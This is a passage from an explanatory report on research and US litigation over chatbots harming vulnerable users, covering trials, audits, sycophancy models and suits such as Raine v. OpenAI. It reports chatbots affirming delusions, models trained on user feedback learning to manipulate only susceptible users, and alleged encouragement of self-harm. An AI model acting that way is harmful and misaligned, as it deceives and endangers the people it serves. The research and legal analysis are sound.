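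The best-known trial is a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's choice), making nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

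The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) than people who used text. People who discussed personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) than people who chose their own topics.

The finding that heavy users fared worse is weaker evidence of causation, because participants chose how long to talk. Those who talked longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the month. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the trial. Because there was no comparison group without a chatbot,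 the fall may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

Even the comparisons between groups no longer have the full benefit of randomisation. They adjust for time spent, which depended on the group. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, and people who used text for 4.4. If a voice affects people partly by keeping them talking, this adjustment removes part of its effect. The results also leave out more than 60% of the people who enrolled, and the kinds of people who dropped out may have differed between groups.

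Some effects depended on how vulnerable users were at the start. Among people already strongly dependent on the chatbot, those who used the expressive voice ended up less dependent than those who used text. But dependence was first measured after a week of use, so this was not a true baseline. People who tended to form strong attachments became lonelier, and people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent. Every participant used a chatbot, so these results can't show whether such people are more easily harmed by chatbots or would have had a worse month anyway.

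### Trials that changed the chatbot's behaviour

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing the exposure that a developer controls. They made an openly available model, Llama 3.1 70B, more or less inclined to befriend the user by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a "steering vector", to its internal calculations. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves, while the least friendly were cold and formal. Friendlier versions were also more sycophantic in a separate test.

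The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their emotional lives or government policy. A second trial, with 1,506 people, involved only one session.

The friendly versions made people more attached. When the week's conversations ended, people who had used them were about 6 points sadder, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had used the cold versions. Some participants came to miss the chatbot more while enjoying it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the friendly versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used them. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

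Friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health (estimated difference 0 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the one-session trial, however, the emotion group was no worse off and the policy group had improved. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that talking about feelings with a chatbot did little good rather than direct harm.

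Other trials have compared a chatbot with something else. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people with access to Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing, reported more positive feelings after six weeks than a control group did. The effect did not differ significantly with users' initial mental health. A trial needs many more people to detect a difference between subgroups than to detect an overall effect, so this is weak evidence that vulnerable users respond as others do. This result from a wellbeing app may also not apply to a general chatbot that affirms a delusion.

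### Why these trials can't detect rare episodes

Suppose researchers gave 500 users of the invented chatbot careful replies and another 500 affirming replies for four weeks. They should expect about 0.03 episodes in total, so in roughly 29 out of 30 such trials nobody would fall ill.

A trial with no episodes would also rule out very little. If none of the 500 people who received affirming replies fell ill, the researchers could be 95% confident only that the four-week risk was below 0.6%. That is compatible with a yearly risk of almost 8%, about 130 times the invented risk.

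Even a longer trial would have to be very large unless it recruited susceptible people. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect if affirming replies double the risk over a year.

| Invented figures | Yearly risk, careful replies | Yearly risk, affirming replies | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.03% | 0.06% | 79,000 |
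| Susceptible users excluded | 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |
| Susceptible users only | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Researchers often exclude people with a psychiatric history from trials to protect them. Here, excluding them would triple the number of participants needed. The trial could still find the correct relative risk of 2, but it would measure an added risk of 100 cases per million people a year instead of 298. Applying that figure to all users would miss two-thirds of the harm.

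Fang and colleagues required only that participants be adults fluent in English, so their trial probably included some susceptible people. But it did not include the kind of use described in the case reports. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, while the 13-year-old girl who became manic had sometimes spent five hours a night with her chatbot.

Researchers who measure everyone's mood or loneliness don't have to wait for rare episodes, but an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If the friendly versions in the British trial had worsened emotional health by one standard deviation in 2% of participants and had no effect on the rest, the average would have fallen by 0.02 standard deviations, which is well within the confidence interval. Kirk and colleagues note that they studied the general population and that vulnerable users may come to explicit harm.

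A trial with 2,300 susceptible people in each group would be expensive but possible. No ethics committee should let researchers assign patients to a chatbot designed to affirm delusions. Researchers could instead compare the chatbot that patients already use with a version that has extra safeguards, and count relapses in each group.

### Simulated users

Because such trials are slow and raise ethical problems, most researchers have studied the chatbots' replies instead. For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 conversations, each with 12 user messages, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity into a delusion and then towards a harmful act. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the conversations and only hints at them in the rest. The researchers sent the messages to eight models and used another language model to score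 the replies.

| | Confirms delusions (0 to 2) | Enables harm (0 to 2) | Suggestions to seek help (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.7 |

In 40% of all conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help. Models also did worse when the user only hinted. Au Yeung and colleagues describe the average score of 0.91 for confirming delusions as a strong tendency to perpetuate them. That is a little harsh, because a score of 1 means that the model carried on without confirming or denying the delusion. The scripts are also limited because the user gets worse whatever the chatbot replies, whereas a sensible answer might have calmed a real person.

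In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used simulated users that respond to the chatbot. A language model played people with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each user also wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. Each combination was run three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

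Scores were highest with users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. They were lower still with simulated healthy adults who had the same six aims. Chatbots also differed in which vulnerabilities led to their worst behaviour. xAI's two Grok models behaved much like the others with users who had OCD, but were far more dangerous with users who had mania.

The chatbots differed in their overall pattern of risk, summarised from 13 scores, and these differences depended on the user's vulnerability (interaction F(64, 1080) = 4.61). F would be close to 1 if the differences between chatbots were the same for every vulnerability. The result for the single score of concerning behaviour was almost the same, F(32, 540) = 4.65. Both results describe how chatbots reply to vulnerable users, and neither shows that vulnerability and the replies interact to cause illness.

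The simulated users were told to provoke unsafe replies, so these scores don't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use. The automated scoring agreed only moderately with clinicians (correlation of 0.49), though two clinicians agreed with each other slightly less (0.41).

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on real people's writing. They found 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and matched them with people who posted about topics such as cooking and physics. A language model imitated each person's style from five posts, then talked to GPT-5 or one of two smaller models for 34 turns. A classifier scored how closely the simulated user's language resembled posts from the first set of forums.

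These scores rose during conversations for users based on the forums about psychosis-like experiences, and fell slightly for the others. When the researchers gave the chatbot the user's current score before each reply, the first group's scores fell instead. This result is more informative than the first because the simulated users were the same and only the information given to the chatbot had changed. The scores are hard to interpret, however. Some of the forums were about excessive daydreaming or feeling detached from reality, neither of which is a delusion, so the classifier may partly measure the topic of conversation. A language model imitating a patient may also drift in ways that a patient would not.

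### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real chat logs from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, instead of simulated users. The researchers selected 589 passages of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. After each user message, they had a different model reply, and GPT-5.1 judged the reply.

In the original logs, 86% of the chatbot's replies showed the delusion-related behaviour that the researchers were looking for, such as endorsing a delusion. GPT-5.4 showed it in 16% of replies. Newer models account for only part of that fall, because GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, showed the behaviour only 50% of the time when the researchers ran it again on the same passages. They had chosen those passages because the replies were bad, so they could expect even the same model to look better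 on a second attempt. The fall from 50% to 16% is a fairer measure of progress, and it is still large.

Progress has been uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64%, worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and one version of Grok 4.20 scored 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to show romantic or similar relationship-building behaviour. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that, except for Grok, newer models usually behaved better than older ones from the same company.

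Chatbots still respond less safely in long conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time. This rose to 41% when Moore and colleagues placed another 350 messages from the same conversation before the passage. A developer that tests only short conversations would tend to overestimate how safe its chatbot is for the people who use it most.

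### Evidence that the behaviour was avoidable

These tests are good evidence that a language model can resist a determined user, although developers sometimes suggest that it will inevitably go along. Given the same 16 scripts in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely confirmed a delusion, while GPT-4o often did. In the 2026 audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale whose lowest score is 1, and the next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02.

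The exact ranking is less certain, because Anthropic's models played the users and judged the replies in that audit. Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They conclude that Claude's lead was not due to favouritism, but they retested only Claude, so we don't know how the other models would have scored with GPT-5 in those roles.

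A chatbot could score well by refusing to discuss anything strange, but this might leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. Most models in *DelusionEval* do not seem to have improved this way, since only about 5% of replies were refusals. In the 2026 audit, replacing one bad reply with a calmer one made the chatbot's next five replies less concerning on average.

In a dispute about a particular user, this evidence helps establish the comparison with a better-behaved chatbot by showing that someone could have built one. It doesn't show that the better chatbot would have kept the user well, because the test scores would be the same even if affirming replies had no effect on anyone's health.

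### Training that singles out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can lead a model to treat users differently without anyone intending it. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some cases and backfired in others.

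A model can learn to target susceptible users without any malice. If most users dislike a manipulative reply and a few reward it, the highest-scoring policy is to identify those few and manipulate only them.

By coincidence, 2% is also the share of susceptible users in the invented example. Suppose the model gave affirming replies to all 20,000 of them and careful replies to everyone else. The affirming replies would cause 200 extra cases a year. If 20,000 users chosen at random received them instead, they would cause about six. In either case, a tester posing as an ordinary user would usually find nothing wrong, since 98% of users would always get careful replies.

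In the earlier examples, susceptible users received more affirming replies because they raised delusional ideas more often, so a developer could say that the user had steered the conversation. But when a model has learned in training to pick out susceptible users, they receive more affirming replies because of how the developer trained it.

Nobody has shown that this explains the behaviour of a commercial chatbot. The 2026 audit found that chatbots behaved worse with vulnerable simulated users than with healthy ones. But the vulnerable users wrote different messages, and any agreeable model might have replied to those messages in the same way. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 gave new weight to users' ratings, but the model flattered people in general.

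Later work gives another reason to distrust quick approval. In the British trial, users rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when a chatbot that seeks friendship is most appealing.

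A chatbot's ability to recognise vulnerable users can also protect them. When Shimgekar and colleagues gave the chatbot a running score of the user's language, it responded more cautiously to the users who needed caution. So the danger comes from what training rewards the model for doing once it has recognised these users.

### How sycophancy could mislead a perfect reasoner

If only people who are already ill can be drawn into false beliefs, a developer could concentrate on protecting them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly. The user wants to know whether some claim is true, for instance that vaccines are dangerous. In the model the claim is false, but the user starts out undecided, with 50% confidence in it. Each round of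 conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. Someone who is 70% confident in the false claim supports it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever statement best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
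4. The user revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, but assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

Because facts favour the truth by 60 to 40, each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5. The user reaches 99% confidence in the false claim after 12 more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call reaching this level of confidence a catastrophic spiral.

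The conversation can feed on itself because the chatbot follows the user's opinion. If the user has confidence *p* in the false claim, the chance that the next reply supports it is

π × *p* + (1 − π) × 0.4

With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), the probability that a reply pushes the user further from the truth is always 0.4, so the evidence gradually leads the user to the truth. When half of the replies are sycophantic (π = 0.5), this probability exceeds one half as soon as *p* exceeds 60%. A single misleading reply takes an undecided user to exactly 60%, and a second one takes the user past that threshold.

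One study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several rates of sycophancy. Spirals into false belief were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users ended up certain of the falsehood. A chatbot that made false statements at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors did not depend on what the user had just said.

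Having the chatbot report only true facts and making the user aware that it might be sycophantic both helped, but neither solved the problem. A chatbot limited to true facts could still choose the ones that suited the user, much as a newspaper can mislead by printing accurate but selective stories about crimes by immigrants. Chandra and colleagues also mention two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

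An experiment with real people supports part of this account. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another example. Among those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with only 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to give. The GPT-5.1 group still became more confident.

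The participants were ordinary adults, and the chatbot was behaving as it normally does. But the study took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. The evidence that confirming examples caused the effect is also weaker than the main comparison suggests. People whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses did not do significantly worse than people whose chatbot was instructed to contradict them (8.4% against 14.1%).

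The ideal-reasoner model shows that a person can become certain of something false without being ill or irrational. It doesn't show that such a person would become psychotic. A delusion usually survives good evidence against it, whereas the ideal reasoner would respond to such evidence. The user in the model never receives any because they talk only to the chatbot. In that respect, the model resembles the hypothetical isolation route to a psychotic episode.

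In the model, a user's risk depends heavily on what they believe at the start. When half of the replies are sycophantic and the conversation has no time limit, an undecided user has about a 31% chance of a catastrophic spiral. A user who starts with 10% confidence in the false claim has about a 0.3% chance, and one who starts with 1% has about one chance in a million. Few people begin a conversation undecided about whether the neighbours are spying on them, but someone with an emerging psychosis may well do so. The same chatbot would then be far more dangerous to them than to a user who reasons in the same way but has no such suspicion.

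## How courts treat victims who were already vulnerable

Courts dealt with injuries to unusually vulnerable people long before chatbots existed, and their rules are fairly settled. Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California, where the Judicial Council, the policymaking body of the state's courts, publishes standard jury instructions that explain the law in plain language.

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused harm. A strict product liability claim requires proof that a product defect caused harm, but not that the defendant was careless. A user's earlier illness can be relevant to causation, to carelessness or defect, or only to the amount of damages, and a defendant may bring it up for any of these reasons.

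### Whether the conduct was a cause

California's jury instruction on causation requires the defendant's conduct to have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Judges usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, which is the but-for test. They leave this test out when each of two causes was enough by itself to produce the harm, which gives a result close to that of the NESS test.

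Under a companion instruction, a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in the harm. A psychiatric illness is such a condition, so to defeat causation the defendant has to argue that the illness would have led to the same harm without the chatbot. The plaintiff has to show that it probably would not have, and some courts apply the doubling-of-risk rule when the evidence is statistical.

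### Taking the victim as found

A jury that finds a defendant wrongfully caused harm must award full compensation "even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered similar injury", according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025). The instruction cites a 1954 decision that a wrongdoer "takes the person he injures as he finds him". Lawyers often call this the eggshell-skull rule, after an imaginary victim whose thin skull cracks under a light blow.

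The rule also covers psychological vulnerability. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1970 under New York law, a 14-year-old girl was in a car crash that caused her no bodily injury. Within minutes she began to behave strangely, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. The trial judge treated the case as if either the crash had caused the illness or she had already been ill. The jury found for the defendants. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the jurors should also have considered whether she had a predisposition that the crash turned into an illness. In the component-cause model, the crash and the predisposition could have been parts of the same sufficient cause.

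The vulnerable-victim rule applies only after the plaintiff has proved the wrong and the causal link. If a family shows only that their son was susceptible and used a chatbot heavily, they have proved neither.

In California, a plaintiff who claims only emotional distress must also convince the jury that an ordinary, reasonable person would have been unable to cope with it, so an unusually sensitive plaintiff may lose. This requirement matters less in cases of suicide or self-harm, which are physical injuries, than in the case of a user who became deluded, lost a job and recovered.

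### Paying for what got worse

Under another California instruction, No. 3927, plaintiffs can't recover damages for a physical or emotional condition they already had, but if the defendant's wrongful conduct made the condition worse, the jury must compensate them for that effect. Suppose a man's delusion would have lasted one month but lasted five because a chatbot kept endorsing it. If the endorsement was wrongful, the developer owes him compensation for the extra four months. Arguing that a chatbot "only exacerbates" a condition is therefore no defence to liability under this rule, though it can affect the size of the award.

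Damages are harder to assess when the plaintiff was well at the time but predisposed to fall ill, because the court must consider what would have happened otherwise. The *Steinhauser* court said that the girl's chance of developing schizophrenia anyway could reduce her damages. In the invented example, a susceptible user who receives careful replies has a 1% risk of an episode each year. Suppose a jury finds that affirming replies caused such a user's first episode, and that the illness will cost the user ten years of earnings. With careful replies, the user would have had about a 90% chance of staying well for all ten years. If a later episode would have stopped the user working for the rest of that time, the expected loss without the affirming replies is about 5% of the earnings, so the jury should reduce the award by about 5%. In the example, 99% of episodes among susceptible users are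 attributable to susceptibility. A developer might prefer to cite that figure, but it has no bearing on how long this user would have stayed well.

The reduction could be much larger for someone on the edge of a relapse. Canadian courts describe such a plaintiff as having a "crumbling skull", because the harm was already coming.

In *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada also considered whether to divide a single injury by percentages. A man with a history of back trouble was hurt in two car accidents and later herniated a disc while exercising. The trial judge attributed 25% of the herniation to the accidents and awarded him a quarter of his damages. The Supreme Court awarded him full damages. It accepted that his old back trouble had contributed, but the accidents had been a necessary part of the cause, and nobody had shown a measurable risk that the disc would have herniated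 without them. This reasoning parallels the point about the fowl's yellow legs.

Often nobody can tell how much worse an illness became, and courts differ on who should bear that uncertainty. In Colorado, for example, a negligent defendant may have to pay for the whole disability if the jury can't separate out the part that was already there. Such a rule could decide a case like that of the 13-year-old girl who became manic, because her records are consistent with the chatbot's replies having had a large effect or none.

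### Rare reactions to a product

Product law has an exception that seems to favour developers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, says that a seller generally has to warn about an allergen only if a substantial number of people are allergic to it. The Restatement sets no threshold, but the number can be smaller if the reaction is more severe. Someone with a unique, unforeseeable reaction to a face cream may have no claim, even if the cream certainly caused the injury.

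The exception for idiosyncratic reactions is consistent with the vulnerable-victim rule because it helps decide whether the seller did anything wrong, while the rule governs what a wrongdoer owes.

A developer could compare a psychotic episode after flattering replies to a rare allergic reaction. The comparison would fail in the invented example, where 2% of users are susceptible. Nobody knows the real figures, but psychiatric illness is common, and OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning makes it hard for the company to call such users unforeseeable now. That estimate dates from October 2025, so a court would have to ask what OpenAI knew, or should have known, when a particular conversation took place.

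The exception mainly concerns warnings. A plaintiff can also challenge the design itself. Under one of California's two tests for a defective design, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Test results showing that other chatbots handled the same delusional messages better would be relevant, because they suggest that a safer design was possible.

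### Suicide and the user's own fault

A defendant may argue that a person's decision to die breaks the chain of causation. A California appeals court set out the traditional rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the victim could still understand the act and resist it, because the suicide is then an independent intervening act. The defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that led to an uncontrollable suicidal impulse. The court allowed wider liability when the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress.

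The rule is hard to apply to chatbot cases, because a person may be able to resist an impulse on most evenings and fail on one, after hours of encouragement. Plaintiffs can also reply that a person's act should not break the chain of causation if the danger of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A pharmacist who ignored a clear suicide risk, for example, could hardly argue that the suicide was unforeseeable. But the law does not always require people to guard against suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI may argue that it owes users of a general-purpose chatbot no more than the pastors owed him, and the families may answer that a company that designs a product for sale has duties that a pastor does not.

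The user's own fault is a separate question. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the defendant has to prove that the plaintiff was negligent and that the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The jury then sets the plaintiff's percentage of responsibility, and the judge reduces the damages by that percentage. Having bipolar disorder is not negligent, but ignoring medical advice might be. A jury would have to consider how far the illness had impaired the person's judgement, and it would compare a teenager with a reasonably careful person of the same age.

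### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that they brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and blamed deliberate design choices. They allege, for instance, that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him practical help with his plans and offered to help him write a suicide note.

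OpenAI's answer of November 2025 makes several separate arguments, which different rules govern:

| OpenAI's argument | Relevant rule | What the argument disputes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT did not cause the death | Substantial factor and but-for cause | Causation |
| He had risk factors for years before using ChatGPT | But-for cause, if he would have died anyway; otherwise the vulnerable-victim and aggravation rules | Causation, or only the amount of damages |
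| ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | Reasonable care; adequate design and warnings | Mainly fault or defect |
| He told ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help | Multiple causes; other people's fault | Mainly OpenAI's share of the damages |
| He misused ChatGPT and broke its terms | Product misuse; comparative fault | Causation, if misuse was the sole cause; otherwise OpenAI's share of the damages |
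| Users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth | Contract terms that limit liability | Legal responsibility, whatever the cause |

Only the first argument is purely about causation. The others could succeed, fail or only reduce the award even if ChatGPT helped to cause the death. OpenAI has conceded nothing by making them, since defendants routinely argue in the alternative. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, the filing refers to misuse only to the "extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event. In the passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, OpenAI argues that misuse "caused or contributed to" the harm, "in whole or in part". The phrase "in part" leaves room for ChatGPT to have been a cause, although "in whole" denies that it was.

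The argument about earlier risk factors is the least clear. According to OpenAI's filing, quoted in Claims Journal, Raine told ChatGPT that he had suffered recurring suicidal thoughts for years. If OpenAI means that he would have died at about the same time without the chatbot, it is denying but-for causation. It then needs evidence about that spring as well as his history, since a person can live with suicidal thoughts for years. If OpenAI means only that he was more vulnerable than most teenagers, the vulnerable-victim rule rebuts the argument.

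The same evidence could even count against the company. The reported account of his history comes from his own messages, which were available to the system when it generated its replies. A jury could conclude that those replies should have been more cautious.

The 100 referrals bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but the jury would need to see the full record, including the rest of the transcript, to interpret that number. The chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed show that the same chatbot can discourage self-harm in many replies and encourage it in a few. OpenAI also says the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively, and LexisNexis quotes the company as saying that its response includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

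The misuse defence looks unlikely to defeat the claim entirely. California's jury instruction on product misuse requires the defendant to show that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. It is hardly extraordinary for a teenager to confide in a chatbot about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called it amazing that OpenAI would blame Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A jury might still give some weight to Raine's rule-breaking when it assigns percentages of fault.

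The case has not produced a ruling on any of this. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with other suits in a single San Francisco proceeding that initially covered twelve cases. Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the proceeding, appointed the plaintiffs' leading lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the proceeding. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 suits by 1 December.

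### A plaintiff who says his diagnosis was used against him

Michael Lines, the Californian with bipolar disorder who sued in July 2026, centres his claim on his susceptibility. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) reports his allegation that he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication, and that it used this information to deepen his engagement during a crisis instead of directing him to professional help. He was already manic during these conversations in 2025. The suit alleges that GPT-4o posed as God and encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. When he told it that he had taken an overdose, it allegedly replied that he was "in control of the next step". Paramedics found him unconscious and revived him. He alleges that the chatbot asked a few days later whether he wanted to try again.

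Lines says that the chatbot "exacerbated my mental health episode", so a developer that replied "it only exacerbated his illness" would be agreeing with him. OpenAI could argue instead that he would have attempted suicide during that episode anyway. This is a serious argument because bipolar disorder carries a high risk of suicide, and his lawyers will need the dated messages to show that the chatbot's replies influenced the attempt. If they succeed, the aggravation rule would limit his damages to the additional harm, which would include the overdose and its consequences but not the mania already under way.

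Lines alleges that he told ChatGPT about his illness, which also weakens any argument from rare reactions. The maker of a face cream, by contrast, can't know which customer has an allergy. Lines also alleges that OpenAI had found in its internal research that ChatGPT could worsen loneliness and isolation, a danger he says is especially serious for people with mental health disabilities. Courts may well have to decide whether a company "knows" what a user tells its chatbot. OpenAI would be making an unattractive argument if it said that the system could use the diagnosis to personalise its replies but that the company could not use it to prevent harm.

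The allegation that ChatGPT used the diagnosis to draw him in is harder to prove than the allegation that it replied badly. An agreeable model might have flattered anyone who claimed to be Jesus. If OpenAI still has the same version of GPT-4o, experts could replay the conversation many times with and without the diagnosis and compare the replies. A difference would show that the disclosure changed the chatbot's behaviour, but not that OpenAI intended the change.

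Other plaintiffs, in seven suits in November 2025, alleged that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or harmful delusions "even when they had no prior mental health issues", Fortune (2025) reported. These plaintiffs don't need the vulnerable-victim rule, but they have to persuade a jury that a chatbot can cause such harm in someone who was well, and that claim has the least clinical evidence behind it.

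### What courts have decided so far

No reported ruling has decided whether ChatGPT caused a user's psychosis or death. Judges have mostly considered whether such claims can go ahead.

The main dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict product liability generally doesn't apply to services. OpenAI says it is a service. The families point to design decisions such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed because they concerned specific design features. That suit was over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the companion service Character.AI. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the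 chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury considered what had caused the boy's death.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would be dispositive, but it would end only the strict liability claims, and plaintiffs could still try to prove negligence. The article's claim that developers can no longer win by saying "we couldn't have known" goes too far for conversations that took place before the first reports of harm, and juries must still decide foreseeability on the evidence. The article also says developers may argue that there is no identifiable defect because nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. Plaintiffs could respond by comparing how often different versions of a model affirm delusions, which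 requires no knowledge of how the model produces each reply. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to pause a separate murder-suicide case while the state courts dealt with their own cases. According to the Daily Journal, he explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk of harm to others. The same reasoning suggests that evidence about suicidal users may not be enough to prove that OpenAI knew about the danger to users with mania.

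Juries have considered a similar question in cases against social media companies. In the first trial in Los Angeles, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood blamed them for her depression and other problems. Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that she had faced serious difficulties before she used social media. Verdicts in California and New Mexico in March 2026 found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). A California jury can hold a company liable for negligence only if it finds that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the Los Angeles jurors can't have thought that the woman's earlier difficulties fully explained hers.

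The verdict is encouraging for chatbot plaintiffs, but it doesn't bind other juries, and it is not scientific evidence that the platforms cause depression. The coordinated California litigation includes nearly 3,000 cases, and the judge has scheduled another trial for March 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*. In a chatbot case, the chatbot's replies to the user are on record, so a jury can judge whether they were dangerous without relying on general evidence about hours of use. This could help either side.

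### The attorneys general

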